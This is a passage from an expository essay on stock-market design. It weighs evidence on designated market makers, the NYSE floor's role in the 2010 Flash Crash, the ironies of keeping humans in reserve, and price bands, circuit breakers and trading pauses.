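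Bessembinder and colleagues estimate that this saved investors about $817,000 a year in each company's shares. That seems too high, because they apply the full spread to every trade, while a customer who only buys or only sells pays about half of it. Even so, the benefit is large for such a small change in the contract. Most of the benefit appeared on other exchanges. They suggest that dealers there quote better prices when they know they can pass unwanted shares on to the NYSE's market maker. Since the duty and the payment change at the same threshold, the test can't show which matters more.

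In Chile, the effects were much larger because the market was less active. Van Kervel and colleagues studied a 2012 reform that raised the trading volume a company needed for its shareholders to be exempt from capital gains tax, but let companies keep the exemption by hiring a market maker. Companies that met only the old volume requirement became 50 percentage points more likely to hire one. Using this difference, the researchers estimate that hiring a market maker narrowed quoted spreads by 179 basis points and raised turnover by 74 per cent. About half of the narrowing came from other traders, who had no obligation. Most companies kept their market makers after the tax benefit ended in 2021. *One for the Money, Two for the Show?* (Theissen and Westheide, 2022) found that additional market makers also helped on Xetra, the German electronic exchange, and that trading conditions worsened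 when their number fell.

In one week of July 2015, two technical failures each halted a different US exchange while all the others stayed open. Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi (2017), in *Designated market makers still matter*, found that one halt, which removed only voluntary traders, left liquidity unchanged. The other closed the NYSE for about three and a half hours on 8 July and removed its designated market makers, and liquidity fell across the market. Spreads widened most in the shares where these firms had done more of the trading.

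The comparison is persuasive because neither failure was planned. But the NYSE halt removed more than the market makers. Bessembinder and colleagues point out that the NYSE also lists these companies and has traditionally been the source of much of the information about their prices, and that some firms keep their computers close to its servers. Their own finding from an exchange that stayed open makes it more likely that the market makers were at least part of the reason.

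None of this shows that the firms would buy during a crash. The NYSE advertises that its designated market makers take part in 7.3 per cent more trading on volatile days, while other market makers take part in 11 per cent less, but those figures don't show whether the firms were buying or selling when prices fell. Mackintosh (2020), in *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?*, doubts that they reduce volatility under stress, but he was chief economist of the rival Nasdaq. More independent support for designated market makers comes from *Do Designated Market Makers Facilitate Price Informativeness?* (2022), which uses the same kind of volume threshold and reports stronger effects in falling markets and when capital is scarce. However, it measures how well prices reflect earnings news, not whether market makers stop prices from falling.

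The most direct evidence comes from Paris. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, identified 148 sharp falls in large French companies' shares during 2013. The average fall was 1.35 per cent in nine and a half minutes. The exchange's records showed which kind of trader each order came from, so the researchers could add up what each group bought and sold every ten seconds.

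In 121 of the falls, which affected only one share or a few, the paid market makers bought as they had promised. The other 27 took place on two days when 13 or 14 shares fell at about the same time. In those falls, the market makers bought only early on, if at all, and then sold. Specialist high-frequency firms sold in the middle of the fall, and investment banks sold towards the end. Slower traders with no contract bought throughout.

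This evidence comes from only two days in 2013. But the pattern resembles that of 1987, and there is a good reason for it, since a market maker in many shares can cover a loss on one with profits on the others, but not when they are all falling. The sellers in Paris were also partly right to sell, since about two thirds of the price fall on those two days lasted beyond the recovery period studied.

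The contract gave market makers little reason to take that risk. A firm that met its terms received up to €22 for supplying the quote behind a €1 million trade, while a firm without a contract paid €55, so the contract was worth at most €77 on that trade. A market maker that bought €1 million of shares at the start of an average fall and sold them at the bottom would have lost €13,500.

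## Keeping people for emergencies: the New York Stock Exchange in the Flash Crash

A market maker who stops buying in a crash may still be useful if he can tell when a price makes no sense. By 2010 the NYSE had handed most of its trading to a matching engine, but it kept people on the floor, partly to set prices by hand when computer trading went wrong. The hardest test of this arrangement was the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share and futures prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

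### Two attempts to combine people and software

The main difficulty was speed. Regulation NMS in effect gave the NYSE one second to answer an order, but a specialist holding an auction among the brokers at his post could need thirty seconds. Beunza and Millo, who followed the exchange from 2003 to 2012, describe two attempts to get around this problem.

The first was the Hybrid Market of 2006. Until then, specialists holding an auction had often frozen the software that executed small orders, because they couldn't settle on one price while the price kept moving. The SEC had accused them of misconduct for this. Hybrid removed the limit on order size and ran the matching engine and the specialists' auctions at the same time, in the same shares. By the time a specialist had found a seller for a buyer, the buyer's order had often already traded elsewhere. "The order walks away from you," one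 specialist complained. Hybrid also took 360 milliseconds to process an order, when rival exchanges took about ten. Specialists' and floor brokers' combined share of trading fell from 19 per cent in 2006 to 11 per cent in the first half of 2007. One specialist firm gave its licence back because it thought nobody would buy it.

Under the Next Generation Model, which replaced Hybrid in November 2008, the matching engine handled ordinary trading during the day, while people ran the opening and closing auctions and took over in special situations and emergencies. The exchange had put current and former floor members on the design team, and it gave the new designated market makers their own trading programs. In 2009 Beunza and Millo watched one of these market makers at work. His program bought whenever a stock moved more than three dollars from its average price, a rule he said copied what he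 used to do by gut feeling. That year the floor's share of trading was back up to 22 per cent.

Beunza and Millo call this design blended automation. The exchange keeps a manual and an automatic way of doing the same job, and uses the manual one only in exceptional conditions. They compare it to an airliner, whose pilots take over from the autopilot for take-off, landing and turbulence.

The NYSE switched a share from automatic to manual trading when its price reached a preset level called a Liquidity Replenishment Point. The exchange had introduced these points with Hybrid and kept them afterwards. vLex's *Self-regulatory organizations; proposed rule changes* lists two types in its outline of the Hybrid rules. "Sweep" points guarded against one large order using up all the nearby bids, and momentum points guarded against a rapid series of trades in the same direction.

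Suppose a share is trading at $50 and its Liquidity Replenishment Point is $49. Somebody sends an order to sell 20,000 shares at the market price. The engine sells 12,000 to bidders at $49 or more. The next bid is $48, so the engine stops with 8,000 shares unsold. The market maker can now ask the brokers whether anybody will pay more, and perhaps buy some of the shares himself, so that all 8,000 sell at, say, $48.75. Automatic trading then resumes. During the pause, the NYSE still displays a price but marks it as one that outsiders cannot trade against immediately. Other exchanges can ignore it and keep trading at $48 or less.

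The specialists' old habit of freezing the software had thus become an official procedure, in which the software now stopped automatically and people decided what price made sense.

### What happened on 6 May 2010

Prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., an asset manager in Kansas began selling 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Daly names the firm as Waddell & Reed in *The Telltale Trade*. The firm's program aimed to account for about 9 per cent of trading, with no limit on price or speed. According to the regulators' final report of September 2010, the firm had sold as many contracts once before, using some manual trading and programs that took price and time into account. That sale took more than five hours, compared with about twenty minutes for this one.

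High-frequency trading firms bought many of the first contracts, until together they had bought about 3,300 more than they had sold. They then began to sell, largely to each other. They traded about 140,000 contracts in all, which made the Kansas program sell faster because its selling rate was tied to trading volume.

Meanwhile, the buyers were disappearing. According to Berman, the CFTC's reconstruction of the E-mini order book showed bids for about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day, fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, and only 15,000 by 2:40. About four minutes later, roughly 1,000 were left. Anyone watching only the bids and offers closest to the current price would have missed most of this decline, because the quantities there had been steady for most of the day and the spread stayed narrow even as prices fell.

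E-mini prices dropped more than 5 per cent in about five minutes. At 2:45:28 CME's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds because the next trades would have set off a chain of stop-loss orders, moving the price by more than six points, or about 0.6 per cent. Stop-loss orders are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. When trading resumed, the price rose from a low of 1,056 to 1,096 by 2:50 and 1,118 by 2:53.

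The Kansas firm sold half of its contracts after 2:45, while the price was recovering, so the size of its order cannot explain the collapse by itself. The market could absorb the selling once there were enough buyers again.

Many individual shares were still heading for their worst prices. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) tracks several of them second by second. The best bid for the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $30 at 2:47:47 to one cent seven seconds later. The household goods maker Procter & Gamble fell to $39.37, 36 per cent below its price at 2:40. At 2:55 a Vanguard fund that holds shares in the whole US stock market traded at 15 cents, even though the market was well into its recovery. Two minutes later, somebody bought shares in the auction house Sotheby's for $99,999.9999 each.

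Most of these absurd prices came from market makers' stub quotes. But 86 per cent of securities never fell more than 10 per cent below their 2:40 price. The worst damage was concentrated in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade like shares and mostly follow an index.

### Why the buyers left

That summer, SEC staff interviewed market makers, high-frequency traders, brokers and fund managers about what they had done that afternoon. The firms said they had pulled back from trading because prices were moving too fast and they had reached their own limits on losses and positions. They also didn't know whether the prices on their screens were real. They couldn't trade on faulty data, and they didn't necessarily want to trade even if the data were correct. Berman says the staff had expected to hear about conflicting rules and broken connections between exchanges.

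Berman uses Procter & Gamble to show how far this went. The share was already down 23 per cent in the minute before it reached its low. He calculates that about $25 million of buying at that price could have stopped the fall, but nobody in the market supplied it. Anyone who had would have made a large profit within five minutes.

These firms had made a sensible reasonability check and stopped trading because a price had moved too far for no apparent reason. But when dozens of firms stop buying within a few minutes because of the same doubt, prices fall further and look even less believable to the firms that remain. A floor broker who held back an order because the price looked odd could usually rely on somebody else at the post to keep trading.

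Unsupervised computers were only part of the problem. Some programs stopped automatically when they reached a limit, but Berman's account also describes people who considered the situation and decided that it was safer not to trade. Many of the firms that withdrew therefore had people available to make judgements, but those people had no agreed way to find out what was happening, and most had no obligation to offer a price in the meantime.

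The withdrawal was partial. According to figures the exchanges gave regulators, their ten biggest suppliers of bids and offers together continued to supply more shares than they took. But the figures don't include the prices at which these firms were willing to trade, and a bid at a 30 per cent discount does little to stop a fall. Berman reports that 17 high-frequency firms, like the market as a whole, had become net sellers by 2:45, and that these firms then traded much less.

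### Did the floor make the difference?

That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at extreme prices. In July, Kissane (2010), a senior lawyer at the NYSE's parent company, wrote to the regulators' advisory committee that other exchanges had cancelled about 15,000 trades and that no NYSE trade had needed cancelling. Beunza and Millo quote this letter as central evidence for their argument that blended automation makes a market more resilient. Arca, an all-electronic exchange with the same owner as the NYSE, cancelled 4,903 trades. They infer that the people on the NYSE's floor made the difference, because Arca had none.

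Beunza and Millo also interviewed people on the floor soon after the crash. When Procter & Gamble's price began to drop, brokers ran to the market maker's post to confer. They knew of no news that could justify the fall. A trader who was there said that prices elsewhere were six dollars below the previous price, while the NYSE's was one dollar below. He said the market makers had to remember that "what's happening everywhere else is not real." An NYSE executive told Beunza and Millo that the share never traded below $56 on the exchange, which is about 9 per cent below its 2:40 price, compared with 36 per cent elsewhere.

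The people at the post had an answer to the question that had driven other firms out of the market. Because the Liquidity Replenishment Point had stopped the engine, they could see who was selling, talk to each other and pause to think. Stephen Wunsch, a specialist in market design whom Beunza and Millo also interviewed, wrote that the partly manual pauses let the exchange apply "old-fashioned reasonability tests".

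This account comes largely from people who worked on the floor or for the exchange, and some of the numbers need correcting. The exchanges themselves chose the threshold for cancelling trades as the market closed, according to SEC testimony that month, and they set it at 60 per cent away from earlier prices. Beunza and Millo write that the SEC cancelled trades more than 20 per cent away. The regulators counted 20,761 cancelled trades in their preliminary report and put the total above 20,000 in their final report. Kissane's figure of 15,000 may leave out Arca, since the total without Arca is 15,858. Beunza and Millo's own table adds up to 20,119.

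The 60 per cent threshold makes the NYSE's zero cancellations less impressive. Between 2:40 and 3:00, around 87,000 trades took place at prices 10 to 60 per cent below the 2:40 price, and none qualified for cancellation. Procter & Gamble's shares could fall by 36 per cent without any exchange cancelling a trade. The NYSE's record therefore shows that it avoided the most extreme prices, but it could still have had many trades at bad prices.

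The last column uses the regulators' figures to compare how often each exchange had to cancel trades. The rates are approximate because about 12 per cent of the cancelled trades took place outside these twenty minutes.

| Exchange | Trades from 2:40 to 3:00 | Trades cancelled | Cancelled per 10,000 trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE | 1,039,233 | 0 | 0 |
| BATS | 1,177,318 | 1,094 | 9 |
| NYSE Arca | 1,110,765 | 4,903 | 44 |
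| Nasdaq | 2,052,647 | 12,306 | 60 |

The comparison favours the NYSE, because it traded only the shares it listed. Only 56 of the 326 securities with cancelled trades had their main listing there, so the other 270 could not have had a trade cancelled on the NYSE, whatever its people did. This is a particular problem for the comparison with Arca, where 225 of the 326 had their main listing, nearly all of them ETFs. Arca's worse record may have been due more to what it traded than to its lack of a floor.

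A fairer test would compare the prices of those 56 securities on each exchange. Beunza and Millo don't do this systematically, although their Procter & Gamble example favours the NYSE. The choice of shares listed on the NYSE doesn't fully explain its record. Accenture was listed there and traded at a cent elsewhere, but the NYSE didn't have to cancel any of its own trades in the stock.

BATS also complicates Beunza and Millo's argument. It had no floor and traded much the same range of securities as Nasdaq, yet it cancelled trades less than a sixth as often. The CFTC and SEC suggest this may be because its system did not renew stub quotes after somebody traded against them. If so, one difference in software achieved much of what Beunza and Millo credit to people.

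The NYSE did more business than usual during the crash, so its lack of bad trades to cancel cannot be explained by a halt in trading. Kissane reports that its market share between 2:30 and 3:00 was 26 per cent, up from 21 per cent on earlier days. The regulators' data also show that the number of trades on the NYSE rose by 56 per cent from the twenty minutes before 2:40 to the twenty minutes after, compared with 28 per cent across all markets.

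### Was it the people or the pause?

The Liquidity Replenishment Points might have produced the same result with nobody on the floor. If automatic trading in a share stops after a small fall, automatic trades cannot take the price down by 60 per cent. CFTC and SEC staff thought the pauses "likely" explained why the NYSE had no cancelled trades, and they did not mention human judgement. The CME's pause also seems to have worked without anyone at the exchange deciding what an E-mini was worth.

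There were probably too many pauses for people to have thought hard about most of them. Beunza and Millo report more than 70,000 on the day of the crash, compared with about 50 on a normal day. If most fell between 2:30 and 3:00, there were almost 40 a second. Each auction lasted thirty seconds, so the market makers would have had to run more than a thousand at once.

The regulators instead counted the securities that had at least one pause longer than a second, and found about 1,000 between 2:30 and 3:00. A security could pause many times, and many pauses may have lasted less than a second, so both figures could be correct. If so, most of the 70,000 pauses ended before anyone could have asked a question, and people could have made a difference only in the longer ones, when brokers had time to run to the post.

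In those cases, they probably did help. A pause stops bad trades, but somebody still has to offer a reasonable price when trading resumes. The E-mini is a single contract with many potential buyers, and a five-second pause was enough for some of them to return. The NYSE listed thousands of stocks, and many of the firms that normally bid for them had switched off their programs. A market maker who was confident a price was wrong could restart trading with a sensible bid. The exchange's officials also credited the market makers' obligations, but market makers on other exchanges were meeting theirs with one-cent bids.

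So the pauses are probably enough to explain why the NYSE cancelled no trades. Human judgement may explain why some of its prices were better than those elsewhere, but the evidence for this is much thinner, consisting mainly of interviews and the well-documented trading of one share.

### Did the slowdown hurt other exchanges?

The pauses may also have protected the NYSE while making prices fall further on other exchanges. When the NYSE slowed down, brokers whose customers wanted to sell at once could send their orders to those exchanges. If few bids were left there, the orders could have pushed prices down to the stub quotes. The regulators raised this possibility in May 2010, along with the opposite possibility that the pauses had attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling.

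The interviews gave the suspicion little support. Firms told Berman's colleagues that the number of pauses had worried them as a sign of market volatility, but the pauses had not stopped them from trading or interfered with where they sent their orders. Most of the affected securities did not trade on the NYSE, so its pauses could not have diverted orders in them.

The NYSE may still have done some harm to other exchanges in the 56 NYSE-listed securities. Most of these firms supplied bids and offers and had their own systems for reaching each exchange, so they were well placed to explain why they had withdrawn, but less well placed to say where an ordinary customer's sell order went when the NYSE paused.

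### The trouble with keeping people in reserve

Even if people on the floor did save the NYSE from worse prices in 2010, they might not be able to do so again. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about factories, power stations and aircraft. She wrote that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, and then leave people to do the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which are usually the hardest.

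Bainbridge gave several reasons why someone in that position may fail. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may now be inexperienced. Knowledge of how to deal with unusual problems also comes from practice, and people recall it more easily when they use it often. Finally, an operator who controls a process by hand always has a rough idea of what it has been doing and what it will do next, while one who takes over suddenly has to work this out during the emergency. Bainbridge noted that operators in some plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

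She also saw that the problem could stay hidden for a generation, because the first people to supervise an automated system can usually draw on experience of doing the job by hand, which their successors lack. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Air France flight 447 is the best-known example from aviation. On 1 June 2009, while the aircraft was over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its speed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the two co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The crew never recognised this, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard. French investigators found that the co-pilots had not been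 trained to fly manually at that altitude. The accident therefore shows how dangerous a sudden handover can be, but it is not evidence that the pilots had lost a skill they once had.

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested skill loss more directly in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of position without a map display, working out the next navigation step or noticing a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks. The study was small, but it suggests that judgement can fade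 sooner than manual technique, and an exchange that keeps people for emergencies needs them mainly for their judgement.

Beunza and Millo answer that the NYSE's market makers practise every day by running the auctions that open and close trading. These auctions require the same skills as an emergency one: collecting orders, judging who wants to trade and choosing a price. They also brought in as much as 70 per cent of specialists' income under Hybrid, so firms had a good reason to employ people skilled at them. Bainbridge had herself suggested letting operators take manual control for a short time in each shift.

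This arrangement is better than what most people kept in reserve have, and it probably preserves the skill of running an auction, but it does less to keep market makers aware of what is happening in the market. The opening auction takes place at a known time, with orders building up beforehand, while an emergency auction starts without warning while prices are falling. During the hour Beunza and Millo spent at a market maker's post in 2009, no broker came by to talk. The market maker was busy following the market on six screens, with his firm's money at stake, but he was no longer hearing from the brokers, who could have told him why somebody was selling.

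The Flash Crash is also limited as evidence about skill, because it came only about four years after Hybrid began, when the floor still had people who had spent their careers setting prices by hand, the first generation in Bainbridge's account. Beunza and Millo doubt that a few short auctions a day can train the next generation, and think that firms earning more from their programs may invest less in their people.

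They also worried that new rules might take away the exchange's power to switch to manual trading, and this largely happened. In 2013 the NYSE gave up its Liquidity Replenishment Points as market-wide price bands came in. It did so "reluctantly" and at the SEC's direction, according to *SIFMA Letter on Proposal to Amend Rule 1000 (with Barrentine Comment)*. A common rule now determines when trading in a share must stop, and the NYSE's market makers then run the auction that restarts it.

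## Automatic pauses and price bands

When a floor broker hesitated over a strange price, he gave himself time to find out whether it was real. He could ask the specialist who the seller was, check the news or phone the customer, and he stopped waiting once he knew enough. Regulators can write the pause into a rule, because a computer can detect that a price has moved too far and stop trading for a set time. It is much harder to specify what anyone should find out before trading starts again.

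An automatic pause has one advantage over a hesitating broker because it stops everyone at once. Berman reports that during the Flash Crash many firms used their own trading pauses, and that these began at different times and worked in different ways. He compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd is standing and half is sitting. A firm that pauses alone withdraws its bids while others keep selling. If all trading stops, the sellers have to wait too, and nobody misses a good price by taking a few minutes to think.

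US exchanges introduced their first common pauses for single shares in June 2010. If the price of a large company's share moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, every exchange stopped trading it for at least five minutes. From April 2013 they gradually replaced this rule with price bands.

### How a price band works

The rule is called Limit Up-Limit Down, or LULD, and a committee of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator runs it. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out how it works. The reference price is the average price of a share's trades over the previous five minutes. No trade may take place outside two bands, which are at

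reference price × (1 ± percentage).

The percentage is 5 for shares of larger companies and the more actively traded ETFs, and 10 for most others. It is higher for shares priced at $3 or less, and it doubles for those of the larger companies in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

Suppose a large company's share has a reference price of $50, so the bands are at $47.50 and $52.50. Somebody sends an order to sell 30,000 shares at the market price. Buyers take 18,000 of them at $47.50 or more, and the next bid is at $46.

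| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11:02:10 | The other 12,000 shares are on offer at $47.50, the lower band. This starts a limit state, in which anyone can still buy at $47.50 but nobody can trade for less. |
| 11:02:25 | Nobody has bought all the shares and the seller has not cancelled, so the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause. |
| 11:02:25 to 11:07:25 | Traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no exchange matches them. |
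| 11:07:25 | The listing exchange holds an auction, which sells the 12,000 shares at $48.60. The new bands are at $46.17 and $51.03. |

Without the band, the next shares would have sold at $46 or less. Under the LULD Plan, the exchange can extend the pause by another five minutes if the auction doesn't produce a price.

The 15-second limit state responded to problems with the 2010 pauses. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee had complained that those pauses stopped trading in a share for five minutes even if buyers came back at once. A single mistaken trade could also trigger a pause, which did nothing to prevent that trade. The committee recommended using a price band first and pausing only if nobody took the other side.

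The bands are meant for sudden moves, and a steady fall may not trigger them. Suppose a share trades at an even pace and loses 1 per cent a minute. Its average price over the previous five minutes is only about 2.5 per cent above the current price, so the share never reaches the lower band. After half an hour it has lost about 26 per cent. A market maker watching the share would have asked why it was falling long before then.

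### How long people need

The committee praised the five-second pause that had stopped the fall in E-mini futures during the Flash Crash, but it doubited that five seconds would always be enough. Many high-frequency firms had shut down their programs that afternoon until senior staff could review the situation and restart them by hand, which takes longer than five seconds. If no buyers returned, the futures exchange's system could repeat the pause with wider price limits. The committee feared this could produce "cascading limits", a series of short pauses that each left time only for algorithms to respond. It recommended that futures exchanges consider a second, longer pause for cases in which the short one attracted no buyers.

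The committee also thought some pauses were too long. At the time, market-wide halts could last up to two hours, partly because the rules dated from when the NYSE needed that long to reopen its shares. The committee suggested cutting the first halt to as little as ten minutes, because a long closure might itself make traders more uncertain.

Some older evidence suggests that five minutes is too short when people have real news to digest. In *Nasdaq Trading Halts*, Christie, Corwin and Harris (2002) compared halts that Nasdaq called because of company news. When trading resumed the same day after only five minutes of quoting, volatility rose to more than nine times its normal level and spreads more than doubled. When it resumed the next day after 90 minutes of quoting, spreads hardly changed and volatility rose much less. The overnight halts also gave investors an evening to read the news,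 so the longer quoting period may not explain all of the difference.

Even a longer pause would not make the seller look at the order again. With only a price band in place, trading in the share pauses, but a program like the Kansas firm's in the Flash Crash could wait and then carry on selling. The human review that the committee had in mind for large orders selling far below the market would hold each order until somebody approved it. The committee also questioned programs that could send unlimited orders to sell at whatever price they could get. It wanted the CFTC to impose strict supervision on firms that sent such orders, including a careful study beforehand of how each program would behave in a volatile market.

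### Exchange-traded funds on 24 August 2015

The bands had their first severe test on the morning of 24 August 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the opening after heavy losses in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 securities, most of them ETFs. That averages almost three pauses per security, so many paused again after trading restarted.

Trading firms normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many of the holdings had not yet opened on the NYSE or were in pauses of their own, so the firms could not work out what a fund was worth or protect themselves while trading it. The S&P 500 index was never down by more than about 5.3 per cent, but one fund that held the same 500 companies in equal amounts briefly lost more than 40 per cent.

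A five-minute pause was little help to anyone who needed prices from shares that were also not trading. The rules for restarting made things worse. NYSE Arca's limits on auction prices led to further pauses. The first reference price of the day was also a problem, because if a fund opened without a trade, that price was the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. For a fund worth $50 with a bid at $20 and an offer at $60, the midpoint is $40, so the price bands would have been centred $10 below the fund's value.

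The exchanges later switched to the previous day's closing price in such cases, and in February 2020 they ended the double-width bands that had applied in the first 15 minutes of trading. These changes were sensible, but people at a specialist's post would have recognized that $40 was meaningless without needing a rule.

### Stopping the whole market

A separate rule halts trading in all US shares when the S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent below its previous close, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). A fall of 7 or 13 per cent stops trading for at least 15 minutes, but only if it happens before 3:25 p.m., and each of these thresholds can trigger only one halt a day. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day.

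The exchanges have changed the thresholds repeatedly since adopting them in 1988. The NYSE recounts the changes in a filing published by the SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021). In October 1997 a fall of 350 points in the Dow, only about 4.5 per cent, stopped trading at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed half an hour later, but by 3:30 the Dow had lost another 200 points and the market closed for the day. Many people thought that the two thresholds had been too low and too close together, and that fear of reaching the second had added to the selling. The exchanges then raised the first threshold to 10 per cent, so the Flash Crash, in which the Dow fell by about 9 per cent, did not trigger it. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading that afternoon, because the first halt no longer applied after 2:30 p.m.

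In January 2016, China repeated the mistake of 1997. Under its new rule, a move of 5 per cent in an index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent ended trading for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the rule's first day. On 7 January it reached the first within 15 minutes of the opening and the second within a couple of minutes of the restart. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed price adjustment.

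### Why a limit can attract prices

Economists call this the magnet effect. Traders who expect the market to close hurry to trade first, which brings the closure nearer.

Suppose a fund needs cash by tomorrow. It holds shares that closed at $100 yesterday and now trade at $94. There is a 70 per cent chance that they will recover to $96 today and a 30 per cent chance that they will fall to the limit of $93. Without the limit, the fund could still sell at $93 as the price fell. Waiting would be worth $95.10 on average (0.7 × 96 + 0.3 × 93), so the fund would wait. If the limit closes the market for the day and the fund expects only $88 the next morning, waiting is worth $93.60 (0.7 × 96 + 0.3 × 88), so the fund should sell now at $94. Its sale pushes the price closer to the limit and gives the next holder a stronger reason to sell.

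If reaching the limit brings only a 15-minute halt, after which the fund expects to get $92, waiting is worth $94.80 and the fund waits. In this example, a short halt does much less harm than a closure. This difference may help explain why a second threshold just below the first was so damaging in New York and China.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive the magnet effect from a mathematical model of a market with and without a halt. In the model, volatility, trading and the chance of a halt all rise steeply as prices approach the threshold. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, where Hui Chen teaches, data on E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020 supported these predictions. The test used a measure of how far the market was from its next halt. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that buyers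 hurry too. It studied a small group of shares that rose to their daily price ceilings while the market was collapsing. By one measure, the magnet effect of the ceilings grew sixfold once the index was within 3 per cent of a market-wide halt.

### March 2020

The current US thresholds triggered four market-wide halts in eight trading days as the pandemic spread. The percentages in the table come from the NYSE's filing and measure falls from the previous day's close.

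| Date | Halt began | Reopening began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The automatic halts worked. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading each time, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the halt ending. The halts also relied on people more than one might expect. The NYSE opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index had fallen 7 per cent, and kept it open until everything was trading again. CME did not receive the data feed that announced the halt, so its staff heard about it on the call and stopped their futures by hand. They were about a minute late each time, and some 4,400 contracts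 traded in those minutes.

A working group of exchanges and industry advisers concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, and it saw no evidence of a magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent. The index had fallen 6.07 per cent on 11 March without reaching 7, and 12.18 per cent on 16 March without reaching 13. But the four halts were a poor test of the magnet effect. The halt on 16 March came one second after the market opened, and those on 9 and 12 March came less than six minutes after. Only the halt on 18 March followed a decline slow enough for anyone to observe how traders responded as prices neared the threshold.

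The finding that the halts calmed the market is also uncertain. Price quotes became steadier after the reopenings, but volatility often fades after a violent opening anyway. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison group and found that the halts made prices more volatile and spreads wider just after trading resumed. The halts also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most, and the study concludes that they were helpful on balance. The WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, reached a similar conclusion, though its own members operate the safeguard.

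In the MIT Sloan summary, Chen asks whether the market needed so many interruptions during a major fundamental shock. In the Flash Crash, prices were wrong, and investors could see this with a few minutes' thought. In March 2020, however, investors had good reason to think companies were worth less, and the index fell further after all four halts. The SEC still made the rule permanent in March 2022.

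### What happens during a pause

Pauses in single shares are much more common than market-wide halts, so researchers have more cases to study. They still have to estimate what would have happened without the pause, since a share that has just moved by 5 per cent is likely to be volatile whatever the exchange does.

Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, compared 1,513 pauses on Nasdaq between June 2010 and June 2014 with similar price moves in the same shares before the rule existed. They also used the orders that arrived during a pause to calculate the price at which the market would have cleared at each moment. This price settled quickly and was a good guide to where the share would trade afterwards. Traders willing to bet against the price move became more active even before a pause began, apparently because they knew the rule would protect them if the move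 went too far.

Hautsch and Horvath found better prices, but the pauses did not calm the market. Volatility and trading volume were higher than in the comparison cases both before the pause and for up to half an hour after it, and spreads were wider. Because the clearing price settled so early, the researchers suggest that having a pause matters more than how long it lasts.

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, reached a more favourable conclusion in Tokyo. The exchange there sets its limits in yen, so similar shares can need different percentage moves to trigger a pause. A limit of ¥30 is 3 per cent of a ¥1,000 share but only 2 per cent of a ¥1,500 share. The same percentage move is therefore more likely to pause the second share, for a reason unrelated to how nervous its investors are. Using this difference in the 500 largest companies from 2014 to 2021, they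 found that pauses reduced volatility and narrowed spreads.

They could also see that this happened because traders used the pause to send in orders on the opposite side, at prices good enough to reverse part of the move. On 13 March 2020, the waiting orders for Toyota shares would have matched at ¥5,850 at nine o'clock. The exchange delayed the opening, more buyers arrived, and the shares opened nine minutes later at ¥5,926.

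The two studies may disagree less than they seem. Hautsch and Horvath compared a market that had the rule with one that did not, so their result includes the effect of traders expecting a pause. Kasahara and Yamada compared shares in a market where everybody already expected pauses, so their result leaves out most of that effect. A rule could make traders more nervous as a limit approaches and still help them once trading has stopped. The pauses also differ. Tokyo's mostly happened at the morning opening and could end as soon as enough opposing orders arrived, while a US pause lasts at least five minutes.

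The benefits in Tokyo were smaller for volatile shares that had recently lost value, particularly when the whole market was falling. That makes sense if a pause works by attracting buyers, who are scarce on such days. In London, however, Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that pauses might not improve trading in the paused share but did help to stop problems from spreading to other shares when the market was falling.

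### Who uses the time

A pause can give every trader at once the time that a hesitating broker used to take, but it cannot ensure that anyone is there to use that time to ask questions. In Tokyo, traders who thought a price was wrong were watching when the pause began and had money to trade on that view. The rule gave them a chance to act but did not require any of them to be there.

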